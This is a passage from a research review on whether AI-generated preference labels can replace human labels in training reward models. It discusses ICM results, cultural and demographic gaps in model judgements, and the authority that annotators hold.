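The follow-up also gives reasons to discount some of the ICM results. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the answer key to sort answers into groups that were all correct or all wrong. If the model recognised one wrong answer, the rule could lead it to label the rest of that group correctly. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. They also found a stray space at the end of the original prompts, which may have lowered the model's scores when it was asked directly.

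Increasing the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 also widened the gap between methods. Training on benchmark labels became about 10 percentage points more accurate on Alpaca and on a set of mathematics problems, while the simpler unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size. They suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, which on Alpaca would have to come from the human labels.

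### An assistant without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. They started with 5,000 unlabelled pairs of outputs and a description of the better output as "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The pairs were too long to fit together in one prompt, so the researchers used a variant of ICM. It divides the pairs into groups, fine-tunes the model on the current labels for all but one group, and uses the fine-tuned model to relabel the remaining group.

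Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on the ICM labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained with the ICM reward model scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. They suspect that the human labels were better on tasks with clear right answers.

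The pattern fits the idea that pretrained models already encode common values. But the judge was another Anthropic reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, and no people compared the assistants' responses. Some of the advantage on chat and safety could therefore reflect preferences the two Claude models share.

ICM did less well on RewardBench, a collection of pairs that tests reward models directly. The Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on ICM labels averaged 79% and trailed the one trained on 5,000 human labels. The difference was clearest on two difficult parts of the test, where the model trained on human labels reached 66% accuracy and most of the others were close to chance. The ICM model did beat one trained on only 512 human labels, by 6%.

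With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM slightly outperformed even 5,000 human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the first version of this work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues also reported that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that human labels are not necessarily less useful for a stronger model. A stronger model may encode more values from pretraining, but it may also learn more from each human label.

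### Preferences ICM cannot find

Wen and colleagues designed one task for ICM to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun and created pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem was always the correct choice, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

Wen and colleagues explain that the preference is not salient to the model, whose concept of a good poem is unrelated to the sun. Llama 70B can presumably detect whether a poem contains the word "sun", so its representations include the distinction, but nothing in the task indicates that the distinction matters. Labels based on the sun, the moon or rhyme would all be coherent, and the ICM score has no term for what a particular person wants. The search starts randomly and moves towards labels that the model already finds likely.

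Adding "prefer poems that mention the sun" to the prompt would supply the missing information. The blog post therefore says that ICM still needs human input, such as a task description or a constitution. The example also complicates Young's approach of dividing the labelling by how common a distinction is in pretraining text, because a model may recognise a feature and still need a person to say that it matters.

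Naming the right value does not always solve the problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels or only labels from an easier task. The method most similar to ICM was bootstrapping, which puts a model's earlier predictions into the next prompt as examples. They did not test ICM.

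In one test, the researchers asked the models whether political statements were factually correct. With nearly every method, including bootstrapping, the labels matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. When the researchers asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the labels from most methods, though not from bootstrapping, matched the comments' toxicity at least as closely as their explicitness. A coherent set of labels can therefore track the wrong concept, and developers would not notice without some reference labels to check against.

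Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to mathematics problems with liberal and conservative claims about what should be done. They wanted confident scores for the mathematics and intermediate scores for the political claims. None of the methods produced this pattern, and confidence was similar on both kinds of item. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model will show less confidence when a value is in dispute.

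### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* applies ICM to moral questions, using four pretrained models from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. The Commonsense Norm Bank (NormBank) tests everyday moral judgement with claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". ICM labels from every model were at least 81% accurate on a sample of 2,024 NormBank items. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

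The ETHICS benchmark divides moral judgement by ethical framework. The table gives the approximate accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model in the experiment.

| Framework | What the model judges | Asked directly | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Whether an action was clearly wrong | 65% | 86% |
| Deontology and justice | Whether an excuse or a claim to deserve something is reasonable | 58% | 80% |
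| Utilitarianism | Which of two experiences is more pleasant | 52% | 60% |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did better on utilitarianism, but ICM raised its accuracy only from 76% to 82%. The paper attributes the weak results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. Another explanation is that the comparisons are close. In the paper's example, someone plays hide and seek with a younger brother, who giggles whenever he is caught in one version and gets tired enough for a nap in the other. A model could have learned which outcomes people value and still have trouble ranking these two.

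ETHICS recruited annotators from the United States, Canada and Britain and discarded ambiguous items, in some cases requiring four out of five annotators to agree. The results therefore show how well models reproduce judgements that these annotators largely shared. The benchmark has also been public since 2020, so its answers may have been in the models' pretraining data.

Another test, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, measures equal treatment. It combines 38 statements about rights with 213 social groups, and a model makes an error when it fails to affirm a group's rights. The average error rate was 12.0% for pretrained models and 9.9% for chat models, and ICM reduced it to 4.1%. The gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

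Some of these errors may be accurate answers, because half of the test describes the world as it is, and many groups do not have every right on the list. The ICM score also favours labels that predict one another, which probably pushes statements that differ only in the group towards the same answer. Uniform answers score well on the test whether or not they come from a belief in equal rights.

The paper then tests whether ICM can replace human labels in training a reward model. ICM labelled 4,000 NormBank examples, and the researchers trained a Mistral-based reward model on them. They used this model to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples, then trained the final reward model on the full set. It reached 71.3–75.4% accuracy on new examples. The paper says this closely approaches the accuracy of a reward model trained the same way on human labels, but it shows that model's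 accuracy only in a chart, without giving the number.

After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the ICM reward model won 71.7% of comparisons against the one trained with the human-supervised reward model. The paper does not specify who or what judged the comparisons. The ICM reward model was no more accurate on moral judgements than the human-supervised one, so the margin may reflect something other than better moral judgement, such as style.

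### Values that depend on the model family

In most of these tests, one answer counts as correct. Christian and colleagues instead examined what reward models favour when several answers are acceptable. Llama-based models favour words about achievement and freedom, which psychologists group under "agency", while Gemma-based models favour words about love and relationships, which they group under "communion".

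Ten reward models scored words from a psychological dictionary as responses to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. When the prompt asked for the best thing, agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the models were responding to the meaning of the question rather than scoring certain words highly regardless of the prompt.

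The difference was one of degree, and medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. Among the ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models also ranked moral words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and those about care, loyalty and sanctity lower.

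To find out whether preference training removes these leanings, Christian and colleagues tracked the small Llama and Gemma reward models they had trained on identical data. With one dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and stopped closing about a third of the way through. In runs that used between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove the gap.

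That figure may not apply to other models or values. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma, and the gap between Qwen and the other two remained after about 100,000 preferences. Christian and colleagues also found striking differences between publicly available Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences, although the training method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

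The controlled experiments started from instruction-tuned models, so earlier post-training could have contributed to the difference. But the same pattern appears in the word probabilities of the pretrained versions, which suggests that the difference comes mainly from pretraining. A value that a model encodes can therefore be specific to its model family.

ICM does not prevent this because it selects labels that fit the model's own concepts. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near their ageing parents. One response emphasises independence and the other family ties, and neither is harmful. If the leanings in single-word answers carry over to full responses, which Christian and colleagues did not test, Llama and Gemma could label this pair differently. Each could still produce a coherent set of labels and score well on benchmarks where most annotators agree.

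## Value distinctions that still need human labels

When an AI label misses the target judgement, developers need to know why, because human labels are the right remedy for only some errors. Young's case for human labels mainly concerns distinctions that pretraining never encoded, but a label can fail in any of three ways:

- **The distinction is absent.** The model's representations lack whatever separates the two responses, so rewording the principle cannot help. Developers have to collect human labels or give the model the missing facts.
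- **The distinction is present but not elicited.** The model could tell the responses apart, but the prompt doesn't bring this out. Developers should change the prompt or the principle.
- **The distinction is present in the form held by the wrong population.** The labels match some people's judgements, but not those of the people the developers want to serve. Developers have to ask different people.

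Young's linear model can express all three cases if each group g has its own target S_g, with its own direction v\*_g and encoding quality ρ_g. A distinction is absent when ρ_g is low. It is unelicited when ρ_g is high but the constitution direction, v_c, has little covariance with the target. The population is wrong when v_c follows v\*_a but the developers wanted v\*_b. Young uses a single v\* for everyone and acknowledges this is a strong simplification.

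### Culture-specific norms

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that researchers derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. In one example from the paper, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One response hopes that the user's faith will bring strength, and another says that healing takes time.

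Participants in every country varied widely on both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that covered only 41% of the human scores. These scores measure what models write, which can differ from how they label responses. When Zhang and colleagues told a GPT-4o judge which value to look for, it picked the response that better expressed that value in 80–91% of cases, depending on the language and dimension.

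They conclude that models contain information about these different values but express only some of them by default. The distinction in the grief pair is therefore already in the model, but the model lacks information about which response a particular group of users wants, so those users have to supply it.

Even the right annotators can't choose the response they want if no pair contains it. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four responses independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. When they asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. Models fine-tuned towards a chosen value on the independent responses beat the original about half the time, no better than chance, while those fine-tuned on the varied responses won roughly 70–90% of comparisons.

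The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a preference dataset that used a different set of annotators than the survey did. The table compares the dataset with PRISM.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
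| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM covers more countries, but it has only one person per prompt, which makes cultural norms hard to separate from personal taste. Its sample is also uneven. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 65% of PRISM's participants are white and more than 40% come from the United States or Britain.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tests labelling more directly. It compares 23 open-weight models with 971 people who had rated English texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy on a five-point scale. It compares the full spread of ratings because averages can hide disagreement. In one example, four men and four women gave a Reddit comment the same average rating for offensiveness, but the men's ratings clustered near the middle of the scale and two of the women found the comment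 not offensive at all.

Their similarity score is 1 when the model's distribution of ratings matches the group's and 0 when the two are at opposite ends of the scale. With no demographic information in the prompt, the models matched White annotators better than Black annotators, by an average of 0.089 for pretrained models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 equals moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point. The models matched college-educated annotators best, but matched men and women equally well.

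The gaps shrank when Occhipinti and colleagues adjusted for differences in the number of annotators from each group, though the order mostly stayed the same. Ratings of single texts are also only indirect evidence about choices between two responses. Still, a developer who treats an unprompted model as an average annotator would probably favour one population.

### Norms that changed after the training data ended

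Suppose an association recently changed its name and asked people to stop using the old one. A user asks for an invitation addressed to its members, and one response uses the old name while the other uses the new one. A model trained before the change has only the old name in its training data, so it may label the new name as a mistake.

When an AI labeler lacks a distinction because a norm has changed, collecting a large set of human labels is wasteful if one sentence in the prompt could describe the change. Noticing the change is the difficult part. Human labels are more useful when nobody has written down the new norm, for example when people gradually begin to find a once friendly phrase condescending.

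Broad preferences seem to change slowly. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returned to 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years after the original study. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Even so, when shown the statements they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited the text when offered the chance, but the changes were small on average. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% of participants to 50%.

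People may endorse their own past words too readily, and their judgements of particular responses can change while their general statements stay the same. The result gives developers some reason to keep using older labels for broad qualities such as honesty or politeness, but little evidence about a specific norm that changed last month.

### One person's tastes

A user shares a short story and asks for feedback. Two responses make the same criticisms, one bluntly and the other gently. A model cannot infer from general knowledge about writing which one this user would prefer, just as ICM could not discover an unstated preference for poems about the sun.

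Describing a person to a model helps it only a little in predicting their preferences. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, each participant's demographic details and their own account of their values and preferences. GPT-4o then read the participant's conversations with four models and ranked them. It identified the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own numerical ratings and explicit rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time, which the researchers used as a ceiling. GPT-4o therefore closed about a third of the gap between guessing and that ceiling.

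The errors mostly disappeared in the averages. Across all participants, the human and simulated rankings showed almost the same strength of preference for each of the four models, with a correlation of 0.99. A developer who compared only the overall results could conclude that AI labels, which were often wrong about individuals, were an excellent substitute for human labels.

Each user may not need to label many pairs. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3.1 8B model on everyone's PRISM choices (the pooled model) and another that also learned each person's preferences (the personalised model). When participants saw one response from each of four models, they chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5% and the original model 22.0%. The difference between the personalised and pooled models narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple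 tests. Most of the benefit came from other people's labels, although a median of 19 comparisons per person may be too few to learn someone's tastes.

AI labels also represent some people's preferences better than others'. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) chose which comparisons should receive true labels, giving extra weight to a designated group and to people whose preferences the AI labels represented poorly. True labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive performance between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels. The preferences in this training experiment were synthetic, so real people's preferences could be harder to learn.

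### Expert judgements

One review of a scientific paper might praise its method as new, while another points out that it combines two known methods. To label this pair correctly, a model needs to know the field and judge how much the combination adds.

*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers that has no connection with the preference dataset, compares a small model with experts on this kind of judgement. Fifteen senior researchers scored material from 25 papers using the same criteria as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The benchmark measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

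κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.688 for identifying which aspect of a paper a comment addressed, but only 0.332 for novelty and 0.330 for the severity of flaws. Most disagreements about novelty and severity were one point or less. Experts may also disagree with one another about novelty, so its low kappa does not prove that the model could not make the distinction.

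*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human annotators in research on user experience, or how people find using a product. The model's kappa with the annotators' majority vote was 0.40, and its judgements were too generous, with a false positive rate of 0.43. Adding one sentence that encouraged conservative judgements raised kappa to 0.48, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.591. Pairs of experts averaged 0.724.

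The added sentence contained no expert knowledge. It corrected a general tendency to approve, so part of the original gap arose because the original prompt didn't elicit judgments the model could already make. The remaining gap might come from missing expertise, poor prompting or both. Expert labels would be most useful on the pairs where the improved prompt and the stronger model still produce labels that differ from the experts'.

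### Fine perceptual differences

People still need to compare responses when the difference depends on a sound, sight or taste that the text doesn't convey. Suppose a user wants two lines of verse to read aloud at a wedding. Two responses have the same meaning and metre, but one has a run of consonants that makes the speaker stumble. Listeners notice this at once, but a labelling model given only the text may miss it. It could also miss the difference between two shades of paint or two versions of a recipe.

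Human labels for such pairs can be expensive because individual choices are noisy. If the better response's reward is 0.2 higher, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose it only 55% of the time. Putting that result two standard errors above 50% would take about 400 independent choices. A handful of human labels could not show whether the model was missing a real difference or people barely noticed it either.

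A low agreement rate also doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant information. It may have learned from text which sound combinations are awkward but not use that information when asked which verse is better. Before paying human listeners, developers can ask the model specifically which version is easier to say aloud.

### Values with an optimum in the middle

Some values have no direction that always means "better". A user who asks how to boil an egg probably wants more than "use hot water" but less than an essay on proteins. Assertiveness and formality work in the same way. Young represents such a value as

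f(h) = −(⟨h, v⟩ − τ)²

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the amount of the quality in a response, such as its level of detail, and τ is the best amount. If τ is 3, responses with detail levels of 1 and 2 have values of −4 and −1, so the more detailed one is better. At levels 4 and 5, the values are −1 and −4, so the more detailed one is worse. Following a principle that favours detail gives the correct label for the first pair and the wrong label for the second.

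The same principle can also help early in training and hurt later. Suppose the detail level of the starting model's responses is Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, and the constitution direction equals v. Training then moves the mean to 2 + λ. The mean reaches the optimum of 3 at λ = 1, and at λ = 2 it is as far above the optimum as it started below. With β at 0.1, λ is 10 and the mean reaches 12, far worse than at the start. If the mean had started at 4, even a small amount of training would have made the responses worse.

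Young calls this a limitation of his framework, but AI labels may still work for such values. If a model represents how well the level of detail suits a question, a principle about suitability could work where "more detailed" does not. The best amount of detail also varies with the user, so developers may need human labels to find it.

Those labels must come from pairs on both sides of the optimum, or people will appear to want more without limit. In PRISM, the instructions kept responses under 50 words. Kirk and colleagues later fine-tuned models on participants' choices from PRISM. When they tested these models, opening responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a response by 1.57. At these lengths, participants may have wanted more information, and their choices can't show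 at what length they would have wanted less.

### Prompts that name or describe a group

If a model knows many groups' norms but defaults to one of them, naming the right group in the prompt might be enough to make it apply that group's norms. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by asking models to judge as a member of a particular group. This prompt improved the average match in 10 of 11 pretrained models but had almost no average effect on instruction-tuned ones.

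Although the average change was near zero, the prompt improved instruction-tuned models' match with White annotators and men but worsened it with Black and Asian annotators and women. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where the match with Black annotators fell by 0.074. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated texts 0.052 more offensive than the overall average, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the prompt still raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The prompts made the models exaggerate how offensive each group would find the texts.

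Pretrained models did not show this asymmetry, but they were worse judges overall because instruction-tuned models began 0.077 closer to the annotators. Switching to a pretrained labelling model would therefore avoid the problem but reduce overall agreement with the annotators.

Describing a group's norm in the prompt gives the model information it would otherwise have to infer from the group's name. Agarwal and colleagues compared the use of such descriptions with training for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. One of their prompts gave Llama 3.1 8B the country's scores on the nine cultural dimensions they used for evaluation. For training, they had language models turn survey answers about what people ought to do or value into preference pairs. The full dataset contains about 500,000 pairs based on 2,000 respondents in 20 countries.

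Training on these pairs matched the countries' cultural profiles better than either naming the country or giving its scores, and reduced the average error by up to 27.7% relative to strong baselines. In a separate test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' responses more representative of their country's values. The test used prompts selected because the models differed most on them, so the contrast would probably be weaker in ordinary use. A larger model might also make better use of the written scores.

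The survey respondents supplied only the values, while language models wrote the preference pairs and marked the preferred responses. Developers who need to know a population's values may therefore be able to use existing surveys instead of collecting every label from scratch, provided the generated pairs represent the survey answers faithfully.

A system can also fill in a missing norm through retrieval, by searching for a relevant text, such as a new professional guideline, and adding it to the labelling prompt. These prompting experiments are only indirect evidence about how well that would work. Retrieval can help only if someone has written the norm down and the model applies it correctly to the pair.

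### From the RLCD result to later judges

Some early failures of AI labels came from weak models and poor prompts. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on labels from LLaMA models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, then tested the reward models on 2,000 human-labelled pairs. On harmlessness, the reward models matched the human choice 35.6% and 45.7% of the time, respectively, below the 50% expected from guessing. On helpfulness, they matched it 60.6% and 66.2% of the time.

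Random errors alone would pull agreement towards 50%, not below it. If every choice by the smaller harmlessness model had been reversed, agreement would have been 64.4%, so its labels disagreed with the human labels systematically. Yang and colleagues note that their labelling prompts contained no worked examples, and that Bai and colleagues had also needed examples and a model well above 10 billion parameters to beat chance. The human labels could contain errors or biases too. They came from Anthropic's earlier data, in which workers had tended to reward evasion, while several of the principles in the labelling prompts asked for helpfulness or discouraged preachy answers.

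The pairs were also often difficult to label. In one, both responses helped the user damage someone's reputation, yet the smaller model gave one a 58% chance of being better. Yang and colleagues improved the data by prompting for one harmless and one harmful response and labelling each by the prompt that produced it. Relabelling these pairs with the 7-billion-parameter model made the trained assistant much worse, but relabelling them with the 30-billion-parameter model made only a small difference.

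On related tasks, more recent judges come much closer to the level of agreement between humans. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judged whether AI responses contained particular violations and agreed with human annotators in 86.7% of comparisons on 90 items, while the annotators agreed with one another in 88.9%. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 rated how strongly 100 responses endorsed limits on rights. Its ratings exactly matched one graduate student's in 80% of cases and another's in 62%, while the two students matched each other in 56%. Both experiments differ from the RLCD test because the judges assessed single responses against stated criteria instead of predicting which of two responses a person would prefer.

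Greater model size seems to help more with reading a text than with representing a particular group. Among the instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested, larger ones matched human ratings better (a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of model size). Across all 23 models, size had almost no correlation (0.016) with how much a demographic prompt helped. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so today's leading models might do better, but developers would need labels from the group itself to check.

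## Human labels as evidence and as authority

So far, human labels have been the standard that AI labels have to meet. Whether a model can replace people also depends on why developers rely on human judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence about a fact, or decide on their own authority.

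### What annotators contribute

In the extension role, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every pair. For example, no fact settles whether a company's assistant should sound excited or neutral, and Coyne thinks the company is largely entitled to choose because it owns the product. Annotators should pick what the designers would pick, and the designers can overrule them. OpenAI's researchers took this view in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators.

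When a label serves as evidence, the annotator's choice gives the designers a reason to change their minds about some fact. If the fact does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a response gives the correct dose of a medicine, designers should ask people with relevant expertise. If it is a fact about a community, such as whether its members find a song's lyrics offensive, they should ask a representative sample or people who know the community well.

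When human labels serve as authority, a choice counts because of who made it. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but he thinks the public should have a binding say in how an assistant handles the question. A lone crowdworker lacks the standing to decide this for the public, but Coyne suggests that a group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developers agree to follow its choices.

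How developers should treat disagreement depends on the role the labels play. If the labels extend the designers' judgment, developers can compare them with the designers' own answers. Agreement between annotators is a sensible check when the labels are evidence about facts. When the labels represent a population, disagreement is part of the result. If 60% of a community finds a lyric offensive, a single majority label omits the view of the other 40%. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers would defeat the purpose of asking a representative group.

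### When an AI label could replace a human one

Coyne discusses AI feedback only briefly, but his account implies a different test for each role. For extension, the case for replacement has three premises:

1. The label should record what the designers would choose.
2. A human annotator's choice has no weight of its own when it departs from this.
3. On pairs of this kind, the model matches the designers at least as often as human annotators do.

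Designers can check the last premise by labelling a sample themselves. The first can fail if what they want is for the label to follow something else, such as medical fact or a community's standards. Matching their guesses about that is then not enough, and the model has to pass the test for evidence:

1. The label is evidence about a fact that does not depend on who supplies the label.
2. The label's value depends only on how reliably it tracks that fact.
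3. On pairs of this kind, the AI labels are at least as reliable as the human labels they would replace.

When human labels serve as evidence of a fact, a model's label should be compared with all the human labels on a pair taken together. If five people are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 84% of the time. Asking a model that is right 70% of the time for five labels doesn't improve its accuracy if it repeats the same answer. When the fact is a community's opinion, the model also has to reproduce the spread of views, and models match some groups better than others.

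For authority, the premises lead to the opposite conclusion:

1. The choice binds the developers because a representative group made it and they agreed to follow it.
2. The model is not a member of that group, and the group has not asked it to decide.
3. The model's choice therefore does not bind the developers, however accurate it is.

Coyne writes that a model applying a constitution supplies evidence or, in some sense, authority, depending on what it draws from its pretraining data. But nobody selected the people who wrote that data to represent a population, so it is hard to see how their writing could meet his own conditions for authority.

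### A model that predicts every vote

Suppose a model always correctly predicts how 1,000 randomly chosen residents would vote on a preference pair. Its predictions show developers what the residents prefer as well as a vote would, and they are much cheaper. But for judging whether a drug dose in a response is correct, the predictions are only as good as the residents' medical knowledge.

If the developers want the residents to decide how the assistant handles election questions, predicting the residents' choices is not enough, even though every outcome is the same. The residents have not decided anything. They have had no chance to discuss the question or withdraw their consent, and the developers alone control when to use the predictions and whether to follow them. For the same reasons, an opinion poll that had never been wrong would be an unacceptable replacement for an election.

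A sceptic could call a vote that never changes the outcome an expensive formality. The objection has some force for labelling, which involves thousands of small choices that few people would want to vote on. Annotators in ordinary RLHF also have little authority to lose, since developers choose the sample, write the instructions and combine the answers. However, developers would mislead people if they used the predictions and announced that the public had decided. Coyne calls such a mismatch between description and practice misattribution, and warns that it can make developers seem less responsible when they still hold most of the responsibility.

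Young's division by frequency leaves out authority as a reason for developers to involve people. Pretraining text contains a great deal about disputed elections, so a model probably encodes the relevant distinctions, and AI labels would be enough by Young's criterion. The public may still have a claim to decide, which it could exercise by choosing the rules that a model applies rather than labelling every pair.

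### Public choice of principles

A public group can choose the principles that a model uses to label the pairs. The AI labels then extend the group's judgement instead of the designers'. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* with 1,002 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

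Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275 statements. An algorithm then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus (GAC):

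GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

A statement's score is its share of support in one group multiplied by its share in the other, which prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.475, while one with 86% support in both scores about 0.74. The effective cut-off was 0.723, which gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the constitution Anthropic had written for its Claude models. The researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

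About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each and kept everything else the same, including the human labels for helpfulness. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. They slightly favoured the model trained on Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

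The public model's answers to opinion survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion, probably because of the principles about impartiality. People can evidently want an assistant that does not answer as they would, and developers who trained a model to imitate the public's opinions would miss that preference.

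The researchers still made many decisions themselves. They wrote 21 opening statements, set the cut-off and removed proposals they considered unworkable, such as one asking the AI to report illegal activity. They also left conflicts between principles to the model. The public constitution asks for the friendliest response and also for the most objective one. Because the training method draws a principle at random for each label, the same pair of responses could receive opposite labels.

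Clearer drafting would remove only some of this discretion. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges, who have to weigh competing interests when rules and precedents do not settle a new case. The experiment also did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, a question that *C3AI* (2025) still described as uninvestigated. It is therefore unknown how much the participants, who had considerable control over the text of the constitution, also controlled the labels.

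### Principles extracted from existing labels

Inverse Constitutional AI starts with labels and works back to principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each labelled pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice.
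2. An algorithm groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers count how often the result matches the original label.
5. They drop principles that do not help or that rarely apply, and keep those with the largest surplus of correct over incorrect labels.

The researchers tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with labels from four people each. GPT-4o already agreed with most of these labels, so the extracted principles could add little. The researchers then reversed every label. With principles extracted from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels on new pairs rose from 27% to 66%. With 324 pairs, it rose from 34% to 61%. A short list of principles can therefore redirect a model against its usual preferences, but in the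 larger test the model still disagreed with about four labels in ten.

The method can also reveal patterns that might surprise annotators. In AlpacaEval, a preference for numbered lists matched 73% of human choices in the pairs where it was relevant. In PRISM, choosing the "overly lengthy" response matched 58%. Findeis and colleagues caution that such matches do not show why people chose as they did, and that several constitutions can fit the same labels equally well.

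Extracted principles are therefore evidence about a set of labels. They would have the annotators' authority only if the annotators read and approved them, and many would presumably reject a rule that favours overly long answers.

### Whether labels record settled preferences

Treating a label as evidence or as authority assumes that it expresses something the annotator thinks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels do not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. The paper distinguishes these answers, called non-attitudes, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and from measurement artefacts, such as a score from someone who has not read the response.

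In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view.

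These figures do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings and classified them by their own reading. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear, because it is 20% of 683 pairs of similar items in the main analysis but 55% of a much larger pool in an appendix.

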